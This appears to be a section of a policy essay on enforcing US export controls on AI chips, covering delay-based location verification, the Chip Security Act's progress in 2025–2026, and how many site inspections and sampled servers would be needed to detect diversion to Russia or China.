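The owner can slow the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Real connections are slower than the speed of light, because light travels through glass fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight. A chip that is where its owner says it is may therefore look too distant if the server is far from it. Near a border, the method needs nearby servers and very quick replies. Hanoi, for example, is about 150 km from China, and light could cover that distance and return in about one millisecond.

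A good result proves that a device holding the chip's key was inside the circle at that moment. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device in Malaysia and run the chip in China. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* therefore calls for protection against tampering, although it says advanced chips already have the functions needed for the basic measurement.

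Reading a computer's serial number during a visit proves much the same thing as receiving a location signal from an AI chip. The visit gives an exact address, while the signal only places the chip within a circle that may be hundreds of kilometers wide. But an inspector may come only once and needs the host government's permission. A server can check the chip's location every hour without anyone entering the country. The signal also identifies the chip, whereas the serial number on a cabinet stays the same even if someone removes the chips.

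A missing response is harder to interpret, because a chip that stops responding may be in China but may also be broken, switched off for repairs, or on a network that blocks outside messages. Someone would have to visit the site to find out. BIS could therefore use location signals to decide which sites to visit first, the choice William Reinsch wanted his staff to have in the 1990s.

Location signals would help least with chips that are legally in China. If Alibaba passed a licensed H200 to a military institute in the same city, the signal would hardly change. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish verifying where a chip is from verifying who uses it and for what. A signal verifies only the location. They suggest that exporters and accredited private auditors could do the verifying, as well as BIS. In the 1990s, Sun altered a document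 before handing it to investigators, which is a reason for caution about exporters. Using auditors with no stake in the sale was never tried.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), Commerce would have a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them, as far as this is practicable.

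The bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals among the options. As ZDNet Korea notes, the bill would not force chipmakers to add tracking technology, although supporters say it mandates location verification. It also would not require a remote off switch, and Commerce could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

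The new bill would let Commerce choose between inspections and company statements, a choice it did not have under the 1997 law. Inspections could create the same backlog on a larger scale. Company statements would take little work, but they would resemble the exporters' records that did not reveal the sales to Russia. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, fairly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare.

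Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. His account is second-hand, and nothing was in writing. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it, but has not publicly denied it.

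A second doubt, raised in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, is whether foreign buyers would still trust American chips that report to a server. The paper also asks whether technology can replace enforcement by institutions, and the silence problem suggests that it cannot do so completely.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defense authorization act, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The computer checks became law the same way in 1997. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. On November 18 negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act, and a final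 text was expected in December.

### From chips to servers to buildings

The Russian shipment shows how much the number of visits depends on where the machines are. Bloomberg reported, according to AI Frontiers, that more than 8,000 chips went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 servers. Each uses about 10 kilowatts, so together they need about 10 megawatts, plus cooling. They would fill about 250 cabinets and fit in one medium-sized data center.

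An inspector starting from the sales record could have needed anything from one visit to a thousand.

| How the 1,000 servers are spread | Sites to visit | Compared with the 104 checks of the law's first year |
|---|---|---|
| One data center | 1 | About 1 percent |
| Ten data centers with 100 servers each | 10 | About a tenth |
| Fifty companies with 20 servers each | 50 | About half |
| A different buyer for every server | 1,000 | Nearly ten times |

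In this case the declared route led to one company, so one or two visits would probably have been enough to reveal a problem. An inspector would have asked the company, a maker of medicines, to show a hall drawing as much electricity as a small town. If the servers were not there, the company would have had to explain who had them. The visit would have had to happen before the chips reached Russia, because after that American officials would have had little hope of seeing or recovering them.

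The same calculation can be made for the chips approved for China, assuming the companies eventually receive all of them. At the pace of BIS's worldwide post-shipment checks in 2025, visiting all 110,000 servers one by one would take more than 60 years. If the chips were in groups of 750, the number the remote-access rule treats as significant, there would be about 1,170 sites to visit, equal to two thirds of the checks BIS made that year on goods of every kind. If they were in groups of 75,000, the size of Alibaba's allotment, there would be about twelve sites.

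### When large data centers are easier to check

Twelve sites are easier to watch than 1,170, and a large data center is also difficult to hide or move because it needs a building, a power connection and cooling equipment that outsiders can see. Electricity use provides a rough check. If an operator reports 1,000 busy servers at a site, the site should draw at least 10 megawatts. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

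An inspector at such a site cannot read every serial number, but a sample can reveal a large diversion. She should choose the numbers from the seller's list and ask to see those machines. If she picked from the racks in front of her, she would never notice the missing ones. With 5 percent of the servers missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

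At two minutes a server, this takes two hours, about as long as agents seem to have had at each site on trips in the early 2000s. If only 1 percent of the servers are missing, the same sample has a 45 percent chance of including a missing one, and she would need to check about 300 servers, which would take ten hours, to raise that to 95 percent. One percent of Alibaba's 75,000 chips is 750, again roughly the amount that BIS considers significant, and a large site can lose that many and still look full.

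The servers also look alike. A hall may contain both legal and smuggled machines, and an owner could borrow a few to fill gaps before an announced visit. Someone may also have removed the chips from a server. To detect this, the inspector would have to query the running system for each chip's identity and trust that nobody had changed the software that reports it.

Scattered servers are harder to inspect but not always harder to investigate. Someone who splits a shipment among fifty companies needs fifty sets of paperwork, and any of the people involved may talk. A single large owner involves fewer outsiders who might talk, and if its government refuses a visit, inspectors can't check any of the chips on the site.
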